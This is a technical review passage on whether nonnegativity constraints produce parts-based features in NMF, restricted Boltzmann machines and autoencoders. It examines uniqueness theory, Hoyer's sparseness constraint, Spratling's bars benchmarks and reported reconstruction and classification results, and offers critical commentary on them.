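The factorization is unique if the scores and the features both satisfy this condition. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), the scores typically satisfy it because they are sparse, but the features often don't in applications such as imaging, where they are not sparse. Checking the condition is also NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for all large cases. *NMF-FFB* (2025), which extends NMF to a model with feedback, therefore claims only that nonnegativity rules out arbitrary rotations, and that full uniqueness depends on further conditions.

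Uniqueness seems to matter for legibility. Fu and colleagues compare five topics that two methods extracted from 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model without a known uniqueness guarantee, put *gm*, *strike* and *flint* in the same topic as *school*, *jonesboro* and *shooting*. Anchor-Free, which has a uniqueness guarantee under mild conditions, separated the General Motors strike from the school shooting in Arkansas. LDA mixed the two stories even though it describes each topic by word probabilities, which cannot be negative. This is a single example, and the methods differ in other ways too, but it suggests that nonnegativity alone does not make a feature readable.

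A unique factorization can still describe the data poorly. Minimum-volume NMF adds a preference for features that enclose the data as tightly as possible, and *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) studies how well it withstands noise. For the two blended images, the tightest fit is the blends themselves, so the method would return a unique answer in which both features are global.

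### Faces that do not come apart

Li, Hou and colleagues (2001), in *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation*, applied NMF to a different collection of faces, the ORL database, and obtained global features. Hoyer confirmed the contrast by running NMF on ORL and on the CBCL photographs that Lee and Seung had used. He obtained parts from the CBCL photographs and whole faces from ORL.

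Hoyer reports that the difference arose mainly because the ORL faces are less well aligned. This fits the theory, since NMF only groups pixels that tend to be bright together. If the nose moves by several pixels from one photograph to the next, the same pixel belongs to a nose in one image and a cheek in another, so no pixel belongs only to the nose. NMF would need a separate feature for each position, as with the swimmer's limbs, and 49 features are too few if every facial part needs many.

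Li and colleagues responded with a variant called local NMF, which also requires the features to be at right angles to each other. This means that for any two features, the products of their pixel values must add up to zero. Since none of these products can be negative, no two features can share a pixel. Local NMF does give local features on the ORL faces, but it can't represent parts that overlap.

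Hoyer found that NMF also fails on small patches of natural scenes. He split each patch into two nonnegative channels, one for places brighter than their surroundings and one for darker places, much as the retina does. NMF returned round blobs instead of the edges and lines at various angles that image processing usually uses to describe such patches.

### Hoyer's sparseness constraint

Hoyer's reply was to let the user fix the sparseness of the features, the scores or both. Rearranging his measure shows what this involves. For a feature with n pixels and a target sparseness S, the two quantities must satisfy

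$$L_1 = L_2\,\big(\sqrt{n} - S(\sqrt{n}-1)\big)$$

The algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step to reduce the squared error. It then replaces each feature with the nearest nonnegative one that has the same L₂ and the L₁ given by this equation. To find it, the algorithm adjusts all the entries to reach the right totals, sets any negative ones to zero, and repeats with the rest. Hoyer's procedure for this step never took more than ten rounds in his tests, even with 10,000 entries.

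If a feature has k equally bright pixels and the rest are zero, L₁/L₂ is √k. On the 361-pixel CBCL faces, a target of 0.8 therefore corresponds to about 21 equally bright pixels, and a target of 0.2 to about 237.

The sparseness constraint can determine which features are chosen when the blended images alone do not. A = (1, 1, 0, 0) has a sparseness of 0.586, while (2, 2, 1, 1) has only 0.10. If the target for the features is 0.586, A and B are the only pair that fits the blended images exactly, and the projection step turns (2, 2, 1, 1) directly into a multiple of A. However, a target of 0.3 selects features close to (17, 17, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 17, 17), which fit just as well. No exact fit exists for targets above 0.586, so the data rule those out, but the user has to choose between 0.586 and 0.3.

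On the ORL faces, Hoyer set the sparseness of the features to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. The features became local as sparseness increased, and the result didn't depend much on the exact value. For the natural scenes, he instead set the sparseness of the scores to 0.85, and the resulting NMF features were edges and lines at various angles.

His tests on the CBCL faces are more informative about the nonnegativity constraint, because in some of them the parts that Lee and Seung had found disappeared. When he set the sparseness of the features to 0.8, slightly above the average that plain NMF produces on these photographs, the features looked much like Lee and Seung's. At 0.2 they were global. They were also global when he left their sparseness free and set that of the scores to 0.8. Each score then had to account for more of an image, and the features came to resemble the typical whole faces of vector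 quantization. In the blends, too, the sparsest scores go with global features. All of these runs obeyed the nonnegativity constraint, so the constraint is compatible with whole faces even on the data in which Lee and Seung found parts.

### Parts that overlap or hide each other

Nobody knows the correct parts of a face, so judging these pictures is subjective. Spratling (2006), in *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, used artificial images whose parts are known and counted how many each method found. In the standard version, an image has 8 by 8 pixels, and each of 16 bars, one for each row and column, appears with a probability of one in eight. A feature counted as representing a bar only if its total weight on that bar was at least twice its total weight on any other row or column, and none of its weights on the bar's pixels was weak.

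The bars in these images occlude each other. Where a horizontal and a vertical bar cross, the pixel has a brightness of 1, the same as in either bar alone, but adding two complete bars gives 2. A model with signed features could subtract the excess at that pixel. NMF can't, so it either leaves the error or breaks the bars into pieces. Many of the features plain NMF learned were bars with missing pixels.

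Spratling compared several versions of NMF with his own neural network, in which each active unit blocks its preferred inputs from reaching the other units. He ran each method 25 times per test. The table shows three of the methods. The middle column shows NMF with Hoyer's constraint and feature sparseness set to 0.5.

| Test | Plain NMF | NMF with sparse features | Network with negative weights |
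|---|---|---|---|
| Bars that add up or never cross | Generally finds the bars | Good results | Finds the bars reliably |
| Standard bars, 100 images | Misses many | 15.7 of 16 on average | 15.9 of 16 on average |
| Bars two pixels wide, with more overlap | Fails | Succeeds | All bars in most runs |
| Bars of unequal width and frequency | Fails | Fails | All bars in 18 of 25 runs |

Plain NMF does well when overlapping parts add, as it assumes, and gets worse as occlusion increases. Laurberg and colleagues saw a similar change in a smaller example that combined pictures of a man, a dog and the sun. When overlapping pixels added up, the factorization was unique, and small errors in the data caused only small errors in the features. They then dimmed the overlap to imitate one figure standing in front of another. Once it was dim enough, the three features became the man without the overlap,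 the dog without the overlap, and the overlap itself, which is a coherent group of pixels but not a recognizable part of the scene.

Hoyer's constraint works on the occluded bars when they are all the same size. The unequal bars are harder because the images, now 16 by 16 pixels, contain both one-pixel-wide and nine-pixel-wide bars. A complete narrow bar has a sparseness of 0.8 and a complete wide one 0.27, so no single sparseness target fits both. Spratling tried the full range of settings for features and scores together, and the method never found all the bars. The best version of NMF, an earlier method of Hoyer's that penalises dense scores, found them all in one run out of 25.

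Spratling's own network did better than every version of NMF on this test, but only with negative weights. With nonnegative weights, it found an average of 14.6 of the standard bars from 100 images and did little better than NMF on the unequal ones. He attributes the difference to how the network handles overlapping bars. Suppose one unit has learned a bar in columns 1 and 2, and another a bar in columns 3 and 4. A bar in columns 2 and 3 half-activates both, and the network represents it as two partly hidden bars. If the first unit gains a negative weight on column 3 and the second a negative weight on column 2, neither responds to the new bar and a spare unit can learn it, so each unit has a clearer meaning.

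In the bars tests, many NMF features were arbitrary pieces of a bar. He argues that the facial "parts" are likewise arbitrary pieces of a larger pattern that the constraints split up without evidence from the images. His own network, trained on the CBCL faces, learned whole-face averages.

The comparison with bars is weaker than it looks, because plain NMF broke up the bars mainly when they hid each other, and in a frontal photograph the nose seldom hides the mouth. But uniqueness theory gives a separate reason to take his conclusion seriously. Nearly every face has a nose, a mouth and two eyes, and parts that always occur together provide little evidence about where one ends and the next begins. The photographs can show which pixels vary together from face to face. A person may recognise the resulting patch as a nose even if its borders depend on the alignment, the number of features and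 the starting values.

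## Competition among inputs for each hidden unit

NMF has no biases or sigmoid, so an explanation of why its features are sparse may not apply to a neural network. In *Learning Parts-based Representations with Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2013) trained an RBM with nonnegative weights and tested it on digits, faces and news stories. Their 2017 paper adds hospital records. The features they found look more like parts than those of an ordinary RBM. Their proposed mechanism, competition among inputs, is less well supported because they argue for it with the unit's bias held fixed.

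### Four inputs and a required sum

Suppose four pixels are lit, each has a weight of 0.25 into a hidden unit, and the unit's bias is zero. The total is 1, which the sigmoid converts to an activation of 0.73. Suppose this is the right activation for the image. If the weights must be nonnegative and training raises one to 0.7, the other three must add up to 0.3, an average of 0.1 each. If training raises it to 1, the others must be zero. Signed weights have no such limit. For example, 0.7, 0.7, −0.2 and −0.2 also add up to 1, so two weights can grow together while the other two offset them.

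Nguyen and colleagues argue that some connections strengthen faster than others during training because the random starting weights differ slightly. For a given bias and firing probability, they reason, each increase must lower the remaining weights, many of which stop at zero, the minimum allowed. Their histograms of the weights at the start and after the first and second passes through the data show more weights near zero each time. But the histograms would look the same if each weight fell independently of the others. The weights also start between 0 and 0.01, so a small decrease is enough to bring any of them to zero.

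### The penalty and the update rule

The nonnegative RBM discourages negative weights without strictly forbidding them. Training maximises

$$\log p(v) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{n,k} f(w_{nk}),\qquad f(w)=\begin{cases}w^2 & w<0\\ 0 & w\ge 0\end{cases}$$

The first term is the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the training data. The number α sets the strength of the penalty, and α = 0 gives back the ordinary RBM. Each step changes the weight between pixel n and hidden unit k as follows:

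$$w_{nk}\leftarrow w_{nk}+\eta\big(\langle v_nh_k\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle v_nh_k\rangle_{\text{model}}-\alpha\,[w_{nk}]^-\big)$$

The angle brackets denote the two frequencies that the usual RBM training rule compares, one from real data and one from the model's own output. The learning rate η is 0.1, and [w]⁻ equals w if w is negative and zero otherwise.

With α = 1, the penalty moves a weight of −0.2 to −0.18 in one step. It acts only on negative weights, so it doesn't change weights of 0.3 or 0.001, whereas a penalty on absolute size would pull both towards zero. The penalty also leaves some weights slightly negative. If the data keep pulling a weight down with a strength of 0.01, the weight settles at −0.01 when α = 1 and at −0.001 when α = 10. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues use the same penalty in their autoencoders.

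The update rule lowers a weight to zero if the pixel and the unit are on together more often under the model than under the data. The rule does not include the sum of a unit's weights.

### A bias that can move

In the four-pixel example, the unit can keep the same activation without any weight shrinking. If the first weight rises to 0.7, the other three stay at 0.25, and the bias falls to −0.45, the total is still 0.7 + 0.75 − 0.45 = 1. Training can make this adjustment in Nguyen and colleagues' networks because it changes the biases along with the weights. The hidden biases in these networks start at negative values to offset the positive contributions from the pixels.

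The lower bias does affect other images, because a unit has only one bias:

| Pixels lit | Total at first | Total with first weight 0.7 and bias −0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Last three | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Whether the new setting is better depends on whether the last three pixels light up without the first, and on what the unit should do in that case. So if the bias is free, a single image gives no reason to prefer some weights over others. That reason has to come from the whole collection of images or from an additional rule.

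### Keeping the total constant

One such rule fixes the sum of the weights directly. Neuroscientists have long used it in models of Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active together. Miller and MacKay (1994) explain in *The Role of Constraints in Hebbian Learning* that these models are typically unstable, because either all connections grow to their maximum or all decay to zero. Modellers therefore conserve or limit the total strength of the connections to a cell. Miller and MacKay found that the outcome depends on how modellers do this.

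Suppose each learning step adds 0.10 to the first of our four weights and 0.06 to each of the others. The sum rises from 1 to 1.28, and there are two simple ways to bring it back to 1. Multiplicative enforcement divides every weight by 1.28, which takes less from a small weight than from a large one. Over many steps, the first weight settles at 0.36 and the others at 0.21. Subtractive enforcement takes 0.07 from every weight, whatever its size, so the first gains 0.03 per step and the others lose 0.01. After 25 steps, the first weight is 1 and the others are zero.

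In real Hebbian models, the growth depends on the current weights. Miller and MacKay analyse the linear case. Multiplicative enforcement leads to the principal eigenvector of the growth process, which is the pattern of weights that would grow fastest without a limit. When all the inputs are positively correlated, this pattern gives every input a positive weight, so the feature is global. Subtractive enforcement instead drives almost every weight to its minimum or maximum.

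Goodhill and Barrow (1994), in *The Role of Weight Normalization in Competitive Learning*, found a similar contrast in networks where hidden units compete to respond to each input pattern. Normalizing the weights by dividing spreads the units' weight vectors evenly over typical input patterns. Subtracting moves the vectors towards the axes, where a unit depends on a single input. *An Analysis of Synaptic Normalization in a General Class of Hebbian Models* describes an exception, a model in which dividing can separate positively correlated inputs, which it usually cannot do.

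Nonnegative weights with a fixed sum aren't necessarily sparse. The nonnegative RBM doesn't fix the sum of its weights, so any competition among inputs for a hidden unit must come from the likelihood and the data.

### Zeros with and without competition

A nonnegativity constraint can produce many zero weights without any competition among inputs. Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, study a single linear unit whose nonnegative weights should bring its output as close as possible to a given target. If the inputs are uncorrelated, each weight is proportional to the correlation between its input and the target, or zero if that correlation is negative. When the target is pure noise, about half the correlations are negative, so the constraint sets about half the weights to zero, even though no input affects another's weight.

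In *Optimal learning with excitatory and inhibitory synapses*, Ingrosso (2020) calculated which weights best map random input patterns to random outputs when the sign of each weight is fixed in advance. Zero weights remain even when the unit also learns the best bias, and they then make up half of all the weights, whatever the mix of positive and negative signs and however strongly successive patterns resemble each other.

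A fixed bias can produce more zero weights. In *Optimal Properties of Analog Perceptrons with Excitatory Weights*, Clopath and Brunel (2013) modeled a cell in the cerebellum as a unit with nonnegative weights and a fixed negative input. When the unit has learned as many associations as it can hold, at least half its weights are zero, with the share depending on the statistics of the inputs and outputs. If it is given more associations than it can hold, the share falls, eventually towards none. The number of zeros therefore depends heavily on what the unit has to learn, even under the same sign constraint.

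Setting half the weights to zero is also far from enough for a parts-like feature, because it leaves 392 of the 784 pixels in a digit image, many more than a pen stroke covers. *Energy Efficient Sparse Connectivity from Imbalanced Synaptic Plasticity Rules* (Sacramento, Wichert and van Rossum, 2015) found that, with nonnegative weights, the share of zeros stayed near 50% when the aim was to recognise random patterns as reliably as possible. The share rose well above that when the learning rule weakened connections more than it strengthened them, which amounts to penalising the sum of the weights. The increase was largest when the unit had few patterns to learn and vanished at full capacity. A small training set can also limit the number of positive weights. *A Fast Coordinate Descent Method for High-Dimensional Non-Negative Least Squares* (2024) proves that there is always a best solution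 with no more positive weights than the rank of the data table. With 50 images, such a solution has at most 50 positive weights, but with 60,000 images the limit hardly matters.

Inputs compete when they are correlated. Suppose two inputs have correlations of 0.7 and 0.5 with the target and 0.8 with each other, and all three variables are standardised, so no bias is needed. Used alone, the second input would get a weight of 0.5. The best signed weights for the pair are 0.83 and −0.17, and the best nonnegative ones are 0.7 and 0. The second input drops out because the first already carries most of its information about the target. If the inputs were uncorrelated, both would stay, with weights of 0.7 and 0.5.

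Slawski and Hein generalise this. For some data, fitting noise with nonnegative weights β is nearly equivalent to solving a slightly modified problem with an extra penalty,

$$\tau^2\,(\beta_1+\beta_2+\dots+\beta_p)^2$$

which acts much like a penalty on absolute size. For standardised inputs, τ² can be at least as large as the smallest correlation between any two of them. For p uncorrelated inputs it is only 1/p, which is too small to help. This is a real source of pressure on the sum of the weights, and it comes from the data. A free bias weakens it, because pixels that are never negative overlap partly through their average brightness, which the bias removes.

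However, this kind of competition is a problem if the goal is to learn parts. It favours dropping an input when neighbouring inputs already carry the same information, as neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke do. A unit that only had to detect the stroke could do so from a few scattered pixels.

An RBM uses the same weights in both directions, which favors keeping the whole stroke. A hidden unit that represents a stroke must also turn on the stroke's pixels when the network reconstructs the image, so it needs a positive weight to each of them. Pixels that tend to be dark when the stroke is present would get negative weights in an ordinary RBM, but the penalty holds those weights near zero. This seems to explain parts-like features better than a fixed sum does, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test the two explanations against each other.

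### Competition among hidden units

The update rule also makes hidden units compete with each other, which is a separate matter. The probability that pixel n is on is

$$p(v_n=1\mid h)=s\Big(a_n+\sum_k w_{nk}h_k\Big)$$

where s is the sigmoid. If every weight is nonnegative, each active unit can only make the pixel more likely to be lit. When one unit takes over a larger share of the lighting, the weights from others to that pixel should fall. A zero in the weight table belongs both to a hidden unit's list of pixels and to a pixel's list of hidden units, so the histograms of weights can't show which of the two kinds of competition produced it.

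Nguyen and colleagues compare this to "explaining away", where accepting one cause of an observation makes other causes less likely. In an RBM, that can happen only during training. Once the image is given, the hidden units switch on independently, so one unit's activity doesn't lower another's. In Spratling's network, by contrast, the units compete while it processes a single image.

Nguyen and colleagues expect hidden units that aren't needed to account for the data to become "dead", meaning that they stop contributing. They count a unit as dead when its average absolute weight is below a threshold, and they average the counts over six thresholds from 0.01 to 0.06. As they enlarged the hidden layer, the ordinary RBM used every unit, but the number of live units in the nonnegative RBM levelled off at about 150. They offer this number as an estimate of the data's intrinsic dimensionality,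 meaning roughly the number of on-off factors in which the data vary. A continuous factor may need several hidden units because each unit is either on or off.

The estimate depends on the definition of "dead". A feature with weights of 2 on ten pixels and zero on the other 774 has an average weight of 0.026, so it counts as live at the two lowest thresholds and dead at the other four, even though it may be a good dot or short stroke. The measure therefore undercounts the most parts-like features. A unit that has learned nothing also counts as dead from the start, because its weights average about 0.005.

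Spratling's bars test has 16 bars, so the right number of features is known. He gave each method 32. Versions of NMF tended to learn the same bar several times, although their contributions are as additive as those in the nonnegative RBM. Two copies of a bar, each at half strength, reconstruct an image as well as one copy does, so nothing removes the second copy. His own network represented each bar with a single unit, with or without negative weights, and its results were the same with 16 units as with 32. Making all contributions positive is therefore not enough to remove surplus features. Copies may be less useful in an RBM, where each one switches on at random, but that would be an effect of the randomness rather than of the nonnegative weights.

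Bresler, Koehler and Moitra (2018), in *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization*, prove that influence has diminishing returns in RBMs whose weights and biases are all nonnegative. Learning that one more unit is on makes a given visible unit more likely to be on, but the increase is smaller when more of the other units are already known to be on. They use this property to give a fast algorithm that learns the distribution of the visible data when each unit has few connections. They also show that without the sign restriction, the problem is as hard as finding a hidden parity rule in noisy data, which researchers believe has no fast solution. The diminishing-returns theorem may not apply to Nguyen and colleagues' networks, because their hidden biases start out negative.

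Even the fast algorithm doesn't recover the hidden units. Bresler and colleagues note that the visible data cannot uniquely determine an RBM's weights and biases. As with NMF, different sets of features can account for the same observations, so a count of live units describes one trained network rather than the data alone.

### Digits, faces and news stories

Nguyen and colleagues trained their networks for 100 passes through the data. On MNIST, the two kinds of RBM differed modestly. Both learned strokes and dots, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as simpler and easier to interpret in the nonnegative RBM.

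They then gave the hidden activations of 500 units to two standard classifiers, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method. The latter labels each digit by comparing it with the four most similar training examples. These are the error rates on the 10,000 test images:

| Features from | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RBM | 1.38% | 2.74% |
| NMF | 3.25% | 2.64% |
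| Nonnegative RBM | 1.40% | 2.34% |

The nonnegative RBM leads to two more errors than the ordinary one with the first classifier and 40 fewer with the second. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it reconstructs its inputs somewhat less well, but on MNIST this did not make the digits harder to classify.

The difference is clearer on faces. On the aligned CBCL photographs, the ordinary RBM learned whole-face patterns, while the nonnegative RBM learned eyes, noses, mouths and eyebrows, much as NMF does. The ORL collection is harder because its photographs, ten of each of 40 people, vary in lighting and expression, and some show glasses. NMF learned whole faces there, as Hoyer had found, but the nonnegative RBM still learned parts of faces.

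The most useful of these comparisons varies only α, so the penalty caused any change in the features. On the ORL faces, they changed smoothly from whole faces to parts as the penalty grew. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether a penalty on absolute size would have the same effect. The comparison also doesn't explain why the RBM succeeded where NMF failed. One possible reason is that the sigmoid levels off, so two features that both light a pixel need not make it twice as bright. This may make it easier for overlapping features to fit the data.

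The nonnegative RBM reduced each news story from 1,000 word entries to 100 hidden activations, which a classifier used to sort the stories into 30 categories. Features from NMF and LDA did better than the raw words when few stories had labels, but the raw words overtook them as the number of labels grew. The nonnegative RBM's features did not fall behind the raw words, although their accuracy stopped improving after about 20% of the training labels were used. They are also quicker to compute than NMF's, because a new story needs only one matrix multiplication, whereas NMF has to fit a new set of scores.

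### Heart-failure records

The hospital experiment is closer to practical use. Nguyen and colleagues predicted unplanned readmission within six months, using records of 1,405 heart-failure patients (median age 81.5) from Barwon Health, a regional health service in Australia. They trained on 1,415 admissions from before September 2010 and tested on 360 later ones, with no patient in both groups. *Learning vector representation of medical objects via EMR-driven nonnegative restricted Boltzmann machines* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) describes another version of the model, developed for medical records.

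The standard method for such data is the lasso, a regression that penalises the sum of its weights' absolute values and so selects a small number of risk factors. If two factors are highly correlated, the lasso tends to keep only one, and it may keep the other if the sample of patients changes slightly. This instability makes its selections hard for doctors to trust. Nguyen and colleagues therefore first trained a nonnegative RBM with 200 hidden units, then applied the lasso to the hidden activations. They hoped the RBM would gather related factors into groups that change less from sample to sample.

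To measure stability, they repeated the training on ten random resamples of the patients and compared the lists of top-ranked factors. The Jaccard index divides the number of factors two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of 100 that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33. The consistency index corrects for chance:

$$C=\frac{RK-T^2}{T(K-T)}$$

where K is the number of available factors, T the length of each list and R the number they share. If K is 1,000, the same two lists score 0.44, and lists that share only ten, the number expected by chance, score zero.

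The table gives accuracy as AUC, the probability that the model ranks a readmitted patient above one who was not readmitted, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC (confidence interval) | Stability of selected factors |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso alone | 0.621 (0.564–0.678) | Well below the nonnegative RBM |
| RBM, then lasso | 0.600 (0.543–0.658) | Lowest of the four |
| NMF, then lasso | 0.569 (0.511–0.627) | Above the nonnegative RBM for short lists, slightly below it beyond about 150 factors |
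| Nonnegative RBM, then lasso | 0.608 (0.551–0.666) | High |

All four confidence intervals overlap, and none of the methods predicts readmission well. The ordinary RBM also compresses the records into 200 hidden units, but it made the lists less stable than the lasso alone, so compression doesn't explain the gain in stability. NMF and the nonnegative RBM work quite differently but were similarly stable, which suggests that the nonnegativity constraint they share is responsible. Sparse weights could also explain the gain, since both methods tend to produce them.

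Even when the list is stable, the explanation isn't purely additive, because positive and negative contributions can cancel in the score the doctor reads. To score an original risk factor, Nguyen and colleagues multiply its weight into each hidden unit by the lasso's weight on that unit, then add up the products. This ignores the sigmoid in between. The lasso's weights can also be negative, so a factor that feeds two hidden units may raise the predicted risk through one and lower it through the other. Its score is then the difference between the sizes of the two contributions.

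## Training autoencoders with penalties on negative weights

An autoencoder learns by ordinary gradient descent, so its designer can limit negative weights in several ways. Some methods rule them out, while others only penalize them, as the nonnegative RBM does. The choice affects readability because many small negative weights can together cancel a large positive one.

### Ruling out negative weights

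Each training step calculates the slope g of the error with respect to a weight w and changes the weight to w − ηg, where η is the learning rate. The simplest way to keep w nonnegative is clipping, which replaces any negative result with zero. Another way is to train a different number u and define the weight as u² or e^u, neither of which can be negative.

Suppose a weight is 0.1, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. An ordinary step would take the weight to −0.1, but these methods give different results:

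| Method | New weight | In the example | Behavior at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | max(0, w − ηg) | 0 | The weight can rise again |
| Square, w = u² | w(1 − 2ηg)² | 0.036 | A weight at zero stays there |
| Exponential, w = e^u | w·e^(−ηwg) | 0.098 | The weight never reaches zero |

Clipping makes features easier to read than squaring or exponentiating does, because it produces weights of exactly zero, and inputs with zero weight drop out of a feature's description. With squaring, each update multiplies the weight by a nonnegative factor, much as Lee and Seung's updates for NMF do. Exponential weights are always positive, so every feature uses every input at least slightly, and a reader has to choose a cut-off below which to ignore inputs.

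Multiplicative updates can also train an autoencoder. *Investigating Nonnegative Autoencoders for Efficient Audio Decomposition*, by Özer, Hansen and colleagues, compares them with clipping on eight piano recordings. NMF had the lowest error on all eight, followed each time by clipping with RMSprop, a method that adapts the step size for each weight. On a Chopin prelude, the error was 46.4 for NMF, 48.1 for clipping with RMSprop, 49.0 for multiplicative updates, and 62.4 for clipping with a fixed learning rate. Burred and Cella (2025) point out in *Audible Networks* that multiplicative updates require a new derivation for each added layer, which makes clipping more practical for deep networks.

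The designer must also decide which weights to clip. In *Part-based approximations for morphological operators using asymmetric auto-encoders*, Ponchon, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2019) clip only the decoder, the half of the network that turns hidden activations back into an image. They argue that clipping the encoder would only reduce its capacity. Özer and colleagues found that training converged better with an unclipped encoder, but Burred and Cella found training much more stable when they clipped both halves. If the encoder keeps its negative weights, the features still add up to the image without cancelling, but positively and negatively weighted inputs can cancel in each hidden unit's total. This makes it easier to read what a unit contributes to the image than what it responds to.

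### Penalising negative weights

Lemme, Reinhart and Steil (2012), in *Online learning and generalization of parts-based image representations by Non-Negative Sparse Autoencoders*, used a decay that depends on a weight's sign. The formula appears in an earlier conference paper by Lemme, Reinhart and Steil (2010), *Efficient online learning of a non-negative sparse autoencoder*. An ordinary training step first gives a provisional weight w̃, to which the method adds

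$$d(\tilde w)=\begin{cases}-\alpha\,\tilde w & \tilde w<0\\ -\beta\,\tilde w & \tilde w\ge 0\end{cases}$$

If β is zero, positive weights don't decay. In the example above, w̃ is −0.1. With α = 0.1 the new weight is −0.09, and with α = 1 it is zero, so the strongest version of this decay is the same as clipping.

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues instead used the quadratic penalty from the nonnegative RBM, with α = 0.003. As in the RBM, a weight that the data push down with constant strength g settles at −g/α instead of zero, because the penalty weakens as the weight approaches zero. Weak pushes are common, so many small negative weights remain. Ponchon and colleagues trained this autoencoder on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and found that up to 32.2% of the weights in its features were negative. (The paper prints "non-negative", but the sentence only makes sense with "negative".)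 The negative weights were smaller than the average positive weight.

When weights are drawn as a picture, with black for −1 and white for 1, a weight of −0.02 looks the same grey as a zero. Yet fifty lit pixels with weights of −0.02 can cancel a lit pixel with a weight of 1.

Ayinde and Zurada (2017), in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, tried to remove these leftovers by adding a penalty on absolute size:

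$$f(w)=\begin{cases}\alpha_1|w|+\dfrac{\alpha_2}{2}w^2 & w<0\\ 0 & w\ge 0\end{cases}$$

They set α₁ to 0.0003 and α₂ to 0.003. The first term, an L1 penalty, pulls a weight toward zero with the same strength however small the weight is, so it should hold a weight at zero whenever the data push it down with a strength of less than 0.0003.

But |w| has a sharp corner at zero, which can make training unstable. For weights between −0.1 and 0, Ayinde and Zurada therefore replace it with the smooth curve w²/(2κ) + κ/2, where κ = 0.1. This curve is quadratic, so its pull also fades near zero. The pull is α₁|w|/κ, or 0.003|w|, exactly the same as that of the α₂ term. Close to zero, the combined penalty is therefore just the old quadratic penalty at twice the strength. The table shows where a weight settles if the data's push stays constant:

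| Push from the data | Quadratic penalty | With an exact L1 term | With the smoothed L1 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | −0.010 | 0 | −0.005 |
| 0.0001 | −0.033 | 0 | −0.017 |
| 0.0003 | −0.100 | 0 | −0.050 |
| 0.0009 | −0.300 | −0.200 | −0.200 |

In real training, the push on a weight changes as the other weights change, and Ayinde and Zurada's histograms show fewer negative weights than under the quadratic penalty alone. But doubling α would have had the same effect on weights near zero, and clipping negative weights to zero would have removed them completely.

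### Does the penalty improve reconstruction?

In their 2010 paper, Lemme and colleagues tested the decay by changing only α. Their autoencoder had 100 hidden units, used the same weights to encode and decode, and adjusted each unit's sigmoid to keep the average activation near 0.2. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits with β = 0, tested it on 50,000 others and averaged the results of ten runs. Sparseness here is Hoyer's measure.

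| α | Squared error per pixel | Sparseness of weights | Sparseness of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0107 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.0149 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.0151 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

Even the mild decay made the weights much sparser, although the method has no term that directly encourages sparsity. The decay also raised the error by about 40%. Banning negative weights completely changed little beyond that.

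Hosseini-Asl and colleagues found the opposite effect on error. They compared their autoencoder with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, Lemme's autoencoder and NMF. The table gives the error as half the sum of squared pixel differences for each image, averaged over the test images. For the faces, they trained on 300 photographs from the ORL collection and tested on the other 100.

| Method | MNIST digits, 196 units | ORL faces, 300 units |
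|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 7.50 | 8.64 |
| Lemme's autoencoder | 4.38 | 15.74 |
| NMF | 2.81 | 7.57 |
| Autoencoder with the quadratic penalty | 1.88 | 5.49 |

They conclude that the constraint makes the network decompose digits into strokes and dots, and that this leads to more accurate copies. But their baseline differs in another way. The sparse autoencoder's loss includes ordinary weight decay,

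$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum w^2$$

over all weights, with λ = 0.003. The new loss replaces this with the quadratic penalty, which covers only the negative weights and has the same strength, α = 0.003. Both networks therefore pay the same price for negative weights, but only the baseline also pays for positive ones.

In this comparison, the nonnegativity penalty loosens a restriction, so any given set of weights has the same or lower total loss than under the old rule. Reproducing a bright stroke requires large positive weights, which the baseline penalizes and the new method doesn't. The looser restriction could account for much of the improvement even if parts-like features contributed nothing. A sparse autoencoder without any weight decay would have been the natural control. The experiment by Lemme and colleagues is closer to that control, since positive weights never decayed, and the error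 rose in that experiment.

The size of the improvement also varies between studies. *Learning a Deep Part-based Representation by Preserving Data Distribution* (Qin, Shang and colleagues, 2020) compared the same two autoencoders on MNIST with the same penalty settings but 500 hidden units. The error was 3.53 for the sparse autoencoder and 3.05 for the one with the quadratic penalty, which is 14% lower. In the original comparison, it was 75% lower. The larger hidden layer may explain part of this difference.

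### Classification before and after fine-tuning

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues also used autoencoders to prepare networks for classification. They trained one autoencoder on the data, a second on the hidden activations of the first, and then a classifier on the hidden activations of the second. The classifier's accuracy at this stage measures how well features learned without labels separate the classes. They then fine-tuned all the network's layers to improve the classification.

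They tested this on MNIST, NORB (photographs of toys in five categories) and 1987 Reuters news stories in ten categories. They used only one autoencoder for the news stories. Each entry gives the percentage correct before and after fine-tuning, averaged over ten runs.

| Features from | MNIST | NORB | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with the quadratic penalty | 84.83 / 97.91 | 75.54 / 87.76 | 57.18 / 81.15 |
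| Sparse autoencoder | 52.81 / 97.29 | 20.00 / 87.26 | 39.00 / 78.60 |
| Lemme's autoencoder | 69.72 / 97.18 | 19.93 / 79.00 | Not tested |

The differences before fine-tuning are large, but some of the baselines seem to have failed completely. On NORB, guessing among five equally common categories would give 20%. On Reuters, the sparse autoencoder and three other baselines all scored exactly 39.00%, which suggests they assigned every story to the same category.

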